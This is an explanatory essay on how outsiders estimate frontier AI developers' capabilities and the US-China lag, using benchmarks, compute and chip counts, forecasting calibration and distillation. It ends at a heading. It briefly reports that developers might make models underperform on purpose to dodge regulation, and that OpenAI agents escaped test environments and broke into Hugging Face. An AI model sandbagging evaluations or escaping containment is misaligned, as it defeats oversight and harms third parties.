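# Estimating what AI developers can do from partial evidence

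## What is being estimated, and when is an estimate calibrated?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Outsiders see only part of what these companies can do. They can test released models, read what the companies publish, and track their chips, electricity use and finances. Governments, research institutes and competitors estimate the rest from this evidence, and some large decisions now depend on these estimates.

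One of them is whether American developers can slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to halt training. He wanted companies to have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to have time to check, and he thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that American companies can slow by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, quotes this passage at the head of an essay.

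Qian asked people in Washington how big the lead has to be and got no clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Figures for the lead itself are easier to find. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has said it is six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes and disputes this remark. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing down on the ground that the country must not lose its lead.

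Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on the length of the slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A six-month lead more than covers that delay. But Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wants a deal with China. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried. He grants that the research lead is only a few months, but he thinks the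 advantage that matters is computing power, where he puts the United States ahead by about nine to one.

Lifland and Parrack nearly agree on the number of months, but they disagree about how much of a slowdown safety requires and whether months of research lead are the right thing to measure.

### Four quantities that share one name

A sentence such as "China is six months behind" can refer to any of four things.

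The narrowest is the *released score*: the number that a publicly available model gets on one test, under that test's settings.

Another quantity is the model's *elicited ability*, meaning what the same model can do when testers work to bring out its best performance. This work, called elicitation, includes finding good prompts, supplying tools and allowing ample computing power. A score can be well below elicited ability if the tester does too little of any of these. It can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it on similar questions. Developers may also have reasons to hide ability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if regulators tighten the rules as measured capability rises, companies might make their models underperform on purpose. According to the paper, auditors would probably catch most such attempts by training the model further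 on the tested tasks and watching for a jump in performance.

*Developer capability* is what a developer's best system can do, whether or not the public can use it. It can exceed what the public can use because of internal models, which a company has trained or uses but has not released. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September 2026, as Parrack notes, so no ranking of released models includes it.

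The last quantity, *one-year potential*, is what the developer could build within twelve months, given the chips, people, money and borrowed knowledge it will have. This one is a forecast, and it depends on what other people do in the meantime.

A single developer's place can differ widely between these rankings, as DeepSeek's does. Its V4.1 Flash model came sixth in the world in September on LiveBench, a public test made up of questions, puzzles and tasks. It scored 81.1, about 3% below the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek is therefore close to level with Anthropic when ranked by released score on that test.

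DeepSeek's elicited ability probably ranks lower. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, publishes an index that draws on a wide range of benchmarks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model on the index in late November was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek could therefore have scored no more than 47. This evidence is only suggestive, because the index is itself a collection of scores and Anthropic released a newer model in the intervening two months.

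The situation may be even worse for developer capability. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If so, DeepSeek has less unreleased capability than its American rivals. But Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models the public cannot use, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

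As for one-year potential, Qian says DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. The analyst behind the LiveBench comparison credits Chinese researchers with skill at getting good models out of domestic hardware, but they would need a lot of it to make up for that difference in computing power.

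### From a gap to a lag

People usually express these gaps in time. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. A lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the level a given model or developer has reached now. If a model released today is as capable as the best model in the world was last March, its lag is the number of months since March.

A small gap in points does not imply a short lag, because the lag also depends on how fast the best score on that test has been rising. DeepSeek and Anthropic, for example, are 2.3 points apart on LiveBench. If the best score had been rising by one point a month, the lag would be a little over two months. If scores were near the test's ceiling and the best one rose by only 0.2 points a month, the lag would be almost a year. (Both rates are invented for illustration.)

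China's lag behind the United States also differs across the four quantities. ChinaTalk starts from a lag of about seven months by public release date, then adds two months as a personal estimate of how much longer American companies hold their models back. It also cites a calculation from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. These figures don't contradict each other. The 13-month figure assumes China could not learn from American models, and by the same calculation, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) makes up about half of that gap.

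Nobody has measured the lag that matters for the decision about slowing down, which is how far Chinese models would trail American ones if the United States slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks about this lag instead of the current one. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchased training materials. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to draw on for the second part. In ChinaTalk's example, following close behind is worth six months of progress to Chinese laboratories, and American laboratories begin holding each model back for six months longer. The Chinese laboratories then lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the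 balance between the two sides may barely change.

On that reasoning, Amodei's ceiling is too low, because slowing for a month would shorten the lead by less than a month. The argument is good, but it depends on how large the American-derived share is, and there is little direct evidence on that, as ChinaTalk itself says.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have about six kinds of evidence, and each bears on some of the four quantities much more than on others.

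| Evidence | What it consists of | Quantity it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Scores on public benchmarks and on held-out ones, whose questions stay unpublished so that developers cannot train on them | Released score; elicited ability, if the testers put in the work; a minimum for developer capability |
| Disclosures | Model documentation, incident reports, executives' essays | Developer capability, as far as the company chooses to tell |
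| Chips and power | Chip sales, data centres, electricity supply | One-year potential |
| Spending | Revenue, investment, salaries | One-year potential |
| Staff reports | Accounts by current and former employees; job postings and headcounts | Developer capability (accounts); one-year potential (postings and headcounts) |
| Real-world use | Customers, user numbers, incidents outside the laboratory | Elicited ability; now and then developer capability |

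Tests of released models put a lower bound on what a company can do, but no public score puts an upper bound on it, because the company may have capabilities it hasn't released. Incidents also provide a lower bound, because they show what a model can do regardless of its benchmark scores. For example, Parrack recounts that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

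Developers have a stake in what they disclose, so the credibility of a disclosure depends partly on whether it serves their interests. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek, when it released its V4 model, acknowledged trailing the best American systems by three to six months. A company gains little by saying this, so the admission is more believable than a boast would be.

Most confusion arises when people use evidence about one quantity to draw conclusions about another. Qian collects examples from the American debate and traces many of them to people mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, or single cases for the overall situation. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which many Americans take as a sign that it will win, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that supply, and AI can't use the power without advanced chips.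 In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it, though the company argues there for keeping that lead and is not a neutral source.

Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, Qian reports, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although a few famous researchers have gone home from American laboratories to Chinese ones. Hiring can be informative when someone looks at it systematically. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) interviewed a researcher from the institute Epoch AI on topics including job postings at Chinese laboratories.

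User numbers and revenue need similar care. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and 80,000 Hours notes that ChatGPT has more than twice that many weekly users. That gap mostly reflects products and markets. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, which is a more useful finding because revenue pays for next year's chips.

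### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose an analyst has specified what to estimate, weighed the evidence, and put the chance that a Chinese developer will match today's American frontier within eight months at 70%. What would make that a good estimate?

An analyst's estimates are calibrated when the probabilities they assign match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated analyst gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration can only be judged over many estimates, because a single event either happens or does not, and both outcomes are consistent with a 70% forecast.

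Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If one model launch in ten sets a new frontier, a forecaster who says "10%" before every launch is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone who wants to know which launch to watch. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both. Write each outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, and lower is better:

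Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven occur. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10, and the average is 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the events and says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who says 95% for the same ten events scores 0.27, which is worse than both.

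Now let a sharper forecaster take twenty events, of which fourteen occur. The overall rate is again 70%. She gives 90% to ten of them, and nine happen; she gives 50% to the other ten, and five happen. Her score is 0.17. She is exactly as well calibrated as the forecaster who says 70% throughout, and the improvement comes entirely from discrimination. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the score always splits in this way:

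Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Here uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and depends on the events, not the forecaster. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the rate at which events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each of those rates and the overall rate, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the sharper forecaster. So the sharper forecaster scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17, and the one who said 95% scores 0.0625 − 0 + 0.21, or about 0.27.

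Checking whether estimates are calibrated requires eventually learning the answers. Released scores are known within days of a launch. A developer's capability may become known months later, when the model ships, or never. What China would build if the United States slowed down can be known only if a slowdown happens. A forecaster's good record on benchmark questions is weaker evidence of calibration on the questions that policy depends on.

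### What a 90% interval promises

Many estimates are ranges. A 90% interval is a range meant to contain the true value about nine times in ten, across many such estimates. If an analyst's 90% intervals always contain the true value, the analyst is making them too wide.

It takes a fair number of cases to detect overconfidence. A calibrated analyst who gives twenty independent 90% intervals should expect two misses. Three or more would occur by chance about a third of the time, so they are weak evidence of overconfidence. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so an analyst with that record is almost certainly overconfident.

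Most public figures for the American lead can't be tested for calibration. "About six months" and "six to nine months" come without a probability, so no later discovery can show that they were too narrow. They also don't specify which quantity is being estimated, which affects how wide the interval should be. Suppose the 90% interval for the lag by public release is five to nine months, and that American companies hold their models back zero to four months longer than Chinese companies do. The lag in developer capability could then be anywhere from five to thirteen months. An analyst who used the five-to-nine-month range for developer capability would understate the uncertainty, even if the measurements were accurate.

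### Moving an estimate when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a new piece of evidence should make. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds assigned before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds assigned after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

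Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company has an internal model far ahead of anything it has released. The company then advertises for a large new team to test models for dangerous abilities. The analyst thinks there was a 60% chance of this if the company had such a model and a 20% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4. The probability is now 43%, more than double the original estimate but still below 50%.

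The likelihood ratio explains why some striking evidence deserves almost no weight. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind", but 80,000 Hours notes that he has an interest in selling chips there. He would have reason to say it whether the gap were two months or twenty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. China's electricity supply is weak evidence for the same reason, since factories would need most of it whether or not the country's AI laboratories were about to catch up. DeepSeek's admission that it trailed is stronger evidence, because a company that believed it was level would be unlikely to make that admission. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but by its full likelihood ratio only if it is independent of the first, so two newspaper stories about the same leaked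 memo count as one piece of evidence.

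## What do chips, electricity and spending reveal about a developer?

To train a frontier model, a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building with enough electricity to run them, and the money to pay for both. Outsiders can look for traces of all three, even if the company discloses nothing about them. Analysts use these traces to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Among models built with similar methods, those with more training compute are generally more capable, so the estimate is evidence about what a developer can build.

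Epoch AI, which tracks more than 3,700 models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish the figure. For those that don't, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate it, and the choice depends on what the developer has revealed.

An analyst who knows about the hardware can use this formula:

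training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. OpenAI wrote that it trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 2,500 V100 chips running for one day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This estimate assumes both the utilisation and the number format, since OpenAI gave neither. The format affects speed because chips work faster on shorter numbers.

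An analyst who knows about the model and its data can count the operations instead:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to run the token through the model and four to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) that Epoch AI lists for it correspond to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute this way when it has the details, because it doesn't have to guess how much of the chips' capacity was used. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those.

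The formula also works less well than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting problems repeatedly, and the size of the training text doesn't reflect the compute used for those attempts. American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

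When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then read off how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's score. Epoch AI takes the median across benchmarks. The method assumes that the unknown model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that newer model's better algorithms would have made the estimate too high. It also leaves out reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering.

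Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute figures for several models and estimating them from scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst published example is DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high. Using compute inferred from scores to show that compute explains scores would also be circular, and Epoch AI tells users of its data to exclude these estimates from such work.

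Epoch AI grades its figures by how uncertain they are. Each grade stands for a 90% interval.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | The developer reports the figure, or analysts have to assume only the utilisation |
| Likely | ±10x | An important detail is missing, such as the number format, which can change the result fourfold |
| Speculative | ±31x | Analysts have to infer both chips and training time, as with GPT-4 |

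"±3x" means from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. At the speculative grade, the top of the interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. An estimate that rough can still rule out a small university project, but it can't show which of two large companies trained the bigger model.

### A worked example: GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. To work out what the company spent on computing in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch had better evidence about the chips and dates than about the total number of operations in training (FLOP), so it calculated the cost directly from the chips and dates.

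The same inputs also give a FLOP figure. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the common 16-bit format. With the low value of every input, including 30% utilisation:

40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With the high values, 100,000 chips, 165 days and 50% utilisation, the result is about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as much.

That range is wider than the inputs justify. Epoch AI gave its figures as 10th and 90th percentiles, so there is a 10% chance that the cluster had fewer than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance that the run took less than 90 days. If 30% and 50% utilisation are also the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the three inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall below their low values is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A low value for one input usually goes with a middling or high value for another,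 so the errors partly cancel.

A simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values together, and repeating the process thousands of times. If each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that fits those percentiles, the median is about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 90% interval is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶, so its ends are less than five times apart. The range from multiplying the extremes is a 97% interval.

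The narrower range assumes that cluster size, run length and utilisation vary independently. If a bigger cluster always went with a longer run and higher utilisation, high and low values would not cancel, and multiplying the low values would give a true 10th percentile. The opposite seems more likely here, since a company with more chips can finish sooner, and that would narrow the range further. But a simulation covers only the uncertainties included in it. If OpenAI used half the cluster for something else, or trained in an 8-bit format that roughly doubles the chips' speed, the true figure could lie outside the range.

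Epoch AI also publishes a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵. This is a quarter of the median hardware estimate and below the low end of the hardware range. The difference seems to come from the method, because Epoch AI appears to have estimated the listed figure from benchmark scores. Such estimates have been off by a factor of five, so the true value could be as high as 3.2 × 10²⁶, well inside the hardware range. GPT-4.5 was also unusually hard to estimate this way, because the largest model in the published accuracy tests used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the method had to extrapolate beyond it.

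The hardware figure is probably closer to the compute OpenAI actually used. Elsewhere in the same list, Epoch AI mentions GPT-4.5 alongside Grok-3, which it puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The benchmark figure is an estimate of how much compute a typical developer of the time would have needed for the same scores. If both are roughly right, OpenAI got less out of its chips on this run than a typical developer would have, and an outsider who had only counted chips would have overestimated the model.

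### From one training run to everything a developer has

A final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Epoch AI used, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost around $390 million. That is about 8% of the approximately $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest paid for other models and experiments.

The $5 billion is an estimate. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The documents also listed $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, but three years would have made it $3 billion. As a check, it noted that OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses were consistent with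 total computing costs of around $6 billion.

Spending can also be used to estimate how many chips a developer used. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion hours, or about 285,000 H100s running continuously for a year. Over the whole price range, the estimate is 190,000 to 380,000. OpenAI also rented older chips, so these figures are H100 equivalents rather than a count of actual H100s.

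Electricity gives another route to the same quantity. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw as follows:

power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.82, and cooling and other losses in an efficient modern building add about 8%. Each chip therefore needs almost 1.4 kilowatts, and the 40,000 to 100,000 chips behind GPT-4.5 would have needed about 55 to 138 megawatts. An analyst can also work backward from a site's power supply. A 100-megawatt site can power about 73,000 H100s.

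When nobody has published a site's power supply, satellite images can help because they show the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and the progress of construction. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another organisation's estimate to produce a range for the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster. The top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, even though the site is known and in a country with a free press, which suggests that the method is imprecise.

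Images and power data are better at setting an upper limit on a site's computing power than at finding the actual figure. A building may be half empty. It may also hold newer chips that do more work per watt, so an analyst who assumes H100s will underestimate it. Neither source reveals who is renting the chips or whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes devices that could infer the type of work from a data centre's power draw, but the owner would have to let inspectors install them. For sites whose owners refuse, IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine satellite and infrared images with human sources, intercepted communications and chip supply-chain records.

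### Counting China's chips

Analysts estimate a country's total computing power by adding up chips made at home, legal imports, smuggled chips, and chips rented in other countries. They first convert each into a common unit, such as H100s.

IFP says the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours says about 50 times. Chip designs and factory numbers aren't enough to estimate China's output, because AI chips also need very fast memory, and China can't make enough of it. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

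Legal imports are easier to trace, but a count of AI chips alone would still miss some of them. This year, for example, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits in the export rules. Nvidia sells these cards mainly for gaming and design.

Smuggling is harder to measure because investigators only see the cases they catch. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Trade statistics give indirect evidence. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, which suggests that a large share of the earlier trade was in chips the rules were meant to stop.

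Estimates of the number of smuggled chips therefore range widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Smuggling cases also don't cover the AI chips that manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC can make for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers. IFP says the United States is choosing not to enforce its rules against this.

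Renting chips abroad is now the biggest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, and satellite images of China can't reveal it. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. IFP reports that the White House has claimed Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

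With so many channels, it is not surprising that estimates of the American advantage differ:

- A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, Just Security reports. That is a ratio of about 5.
- IFP's report on automated AI research puts the American advantage at about 10x.
- The 16x ratio between the top American and Chinese labs comes from IFP's estimate of China's dependence on American models. According to ChinaTalk, it already counts what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

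The estimates differ partly because they count different things and have different dates. The Federal Reserve compared countries, while the 16x figure compares leading AI labs. Both could be right if American labs hold a larger share of their country's chips. None of the three estimates comes with an interval, so the spread from 5x to 16x is the best available guide to the uncertainty, though the real uncertainty could be greater.

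One cross-check favours the estimate that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, rather than 10 times. If the United States produces 50 times as much as China each year, a ratio of 16 implies that China produces about a third of what it uses. That fits the 80,000 Hours projection that American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese computing power by the end of next year. A ratio of 10 would imply that China produces only a fifth. The check is rough because it compares a year's production with a stock of chips built up over several years.

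The ratio is probably also rising. The American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the American government said on 16 November it would restrict access further.

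### Turning a compute ratio into months

A simple calculation can test IFP's claim that a 16x advantage in compute is worth about 13 months.

Frontier developers improve in two ways. They use more hardware each year, and they find better algorithms that get more out of the same hardware. The product of the two is called effective compute. Suppose hardware grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is where the leader was

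12 × ln(16) / ln(15) ≈ 12 months ago.

That is close to IFP's 13 months, which would correspond to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. If it grows 30-fold a year, the same ratio corresponds to a lag of only 10 months. Faster progress shortens the lag because the leader was at the follower's current level more recently. IFP suggests elsewhere that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual hardware growth, that would make a 16x ratio equal to a lag of less than nine months.

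The calculation assumes that Chinese labs know everything American labs know about algorithms and lack only the hardware. If their algorithms are instead as out of date as their models, algorithmic progress no longer helps them stay close. Only the fivefold growth in hardware counts, and the lag becomes almost 21 months.

| American compute advantage | Growth of 15x a year, shared algorithms | Growth of 30x a year, shared algorithms | Hardware growth of 5x a year, algorithms as old as the models |
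|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3x | 7 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10x | 10 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 16x | 12 months | 10 months | 21 months |

IFP's 13 months is therefore a reasonable central figure, but plausible inputs give 6 to 21 months. The assumption about algorithms affects the estimate more than the exact growth rate does. That assumption may also explain why Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates an advantage of only 10x with one to two years.

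The conversion is also weak because it treats a ratio of total compute as a ratio of training compute, although a country with few chips can concentrate them on one run. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls are less effective against a single training run than against a whole industry. The available numbers give no sign that concentration had closed the gap by mid-2025. Epoch AI lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighteenth of the figure for Grok-3. But neither model is a good guide to its country's best work, since both were probably inefficient for their size.

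### Do labs with fewer chips innovate faster?

Many people think a shortage of chips makes Chinese labs more inventive, especially since DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have trained a rival to the best American models for $6 million. If they were right, chip counts would overstate the American lead.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho grants that labs short of compute have more reason to look for savings and try risky methods. A failed experiment costs more when the training run is many times larger, so labs with more compute may stick to methods they trust. DeepSeek has developed widely admired techniques. Its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for its earlier model o1, although the o1 figure is a guess.

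But finding new algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether ideas still work at a large scale. Experiments use most of AI companies' computing budgets. Rich labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions also give larger savings at larger scales, which favours the labs with the most chips. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that rich labs are more likely to innovate faster.

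His list of inventions is short and hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how often smaller improvements appear. Still, Chinese labs' own inventions would have to make each chip far more productive to shorten the lag much. If they doubled what the labs got out of each chip, a 16x disadvantage would shrink to 8x, and the lag at 15-fold growth a year would fall by only about three months.

Copying other labs' inventions is a more promising way to save compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1. These examples support the assumption of shared algorithms. But copying can't explain why Chinese labs do better than that assumption predicts, because American labs also adopt ideas from Chinese ones, and a lab that learns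 of a new method still needs months for a new training run.

### How much does distillation recover?

Chinese models seem to do better than their chips would predict. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which by its estimate recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months they would otherwise lag. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two statements are equivalent because four times as many chips would cut a 16x disadvantage to 4x, which is halfway between 1 and 16 on a logarithmic scale.

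A fourfold saving is plausible. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. At 15-fold growth a year, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight, so IFP's figure is in the middle. The evidence for Epoch's guess is thin, though. Some of it comes from tests in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. These saved more than a hundredfold in compute on a set of mathematics problems, by some readings, but only severalfold on graduate-level science questions. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. According to ChinaTalk, IFP also relied on the R1 experiments, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it would be if they had used separate evidence.

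The results for mathematics and science differ so much that a single estimate of how many months a developer is behind may be misleading. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can choose its questions to target specific skills. A developer that does this could nearly catch up in coding while staying a year behind in everything else.

Others give different totals. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This is in line with IFP's report, which cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to a current lead of eight. For a 10x advantage to give a 15-month lead, effective compute would have to grow only about sixfold a year. The industry that produced the estimate also wants the government's help against distillation.

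Some researchers think these claims exaggerate the benefits of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what Anthropic says three Chinese companies used Claude for, and found the likely benefit very mixed. Reasoning ability also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which distillation can't fully replace.

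How much a lab gains from distillation depends on its compute, so an estimate can't simply subtract distillation from the compute gap. Smaller models learn less from a teacher model. In the R1 experiments, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A Chinese lab that lacks the compute to train and run large models therefore gains less from distillation, as IFP argues, so tighter chip controls would also reduce the 6.5 months.

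Anthropic's new defences against distillation may soon provide a better test. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts and IFP is right, China's lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. An estimate in Tom's Hardware already shows it growing to nine. But the United States tightened its chip rules at about the same time, and a shortage of chips would also increase the lag. Comparing subjects could help to separate the two causes. American labs now hide their models' reasoning, and ChinaTalk expects this to work best for mathematics problems and similar tasks, where copiers mainly want the reasoning. In coding, copiers can still see the actions a model takes. If Chinese models fall behind in mathematics but keep up in coding, the loss of distillation is the more likely cause, because a shortage of chips should slow progress in both.

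## What do tests of released models reveal, and why do the results disagree?

Counting chips gives a rough idea of what Chinese developers should be able to build, and testing their models shows what they have built. The leading Chinese models are unusually easy to test because they are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download and run them. Several organisations tested them in 2026, and their estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months, although they often tested the same models.

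### Item response theory

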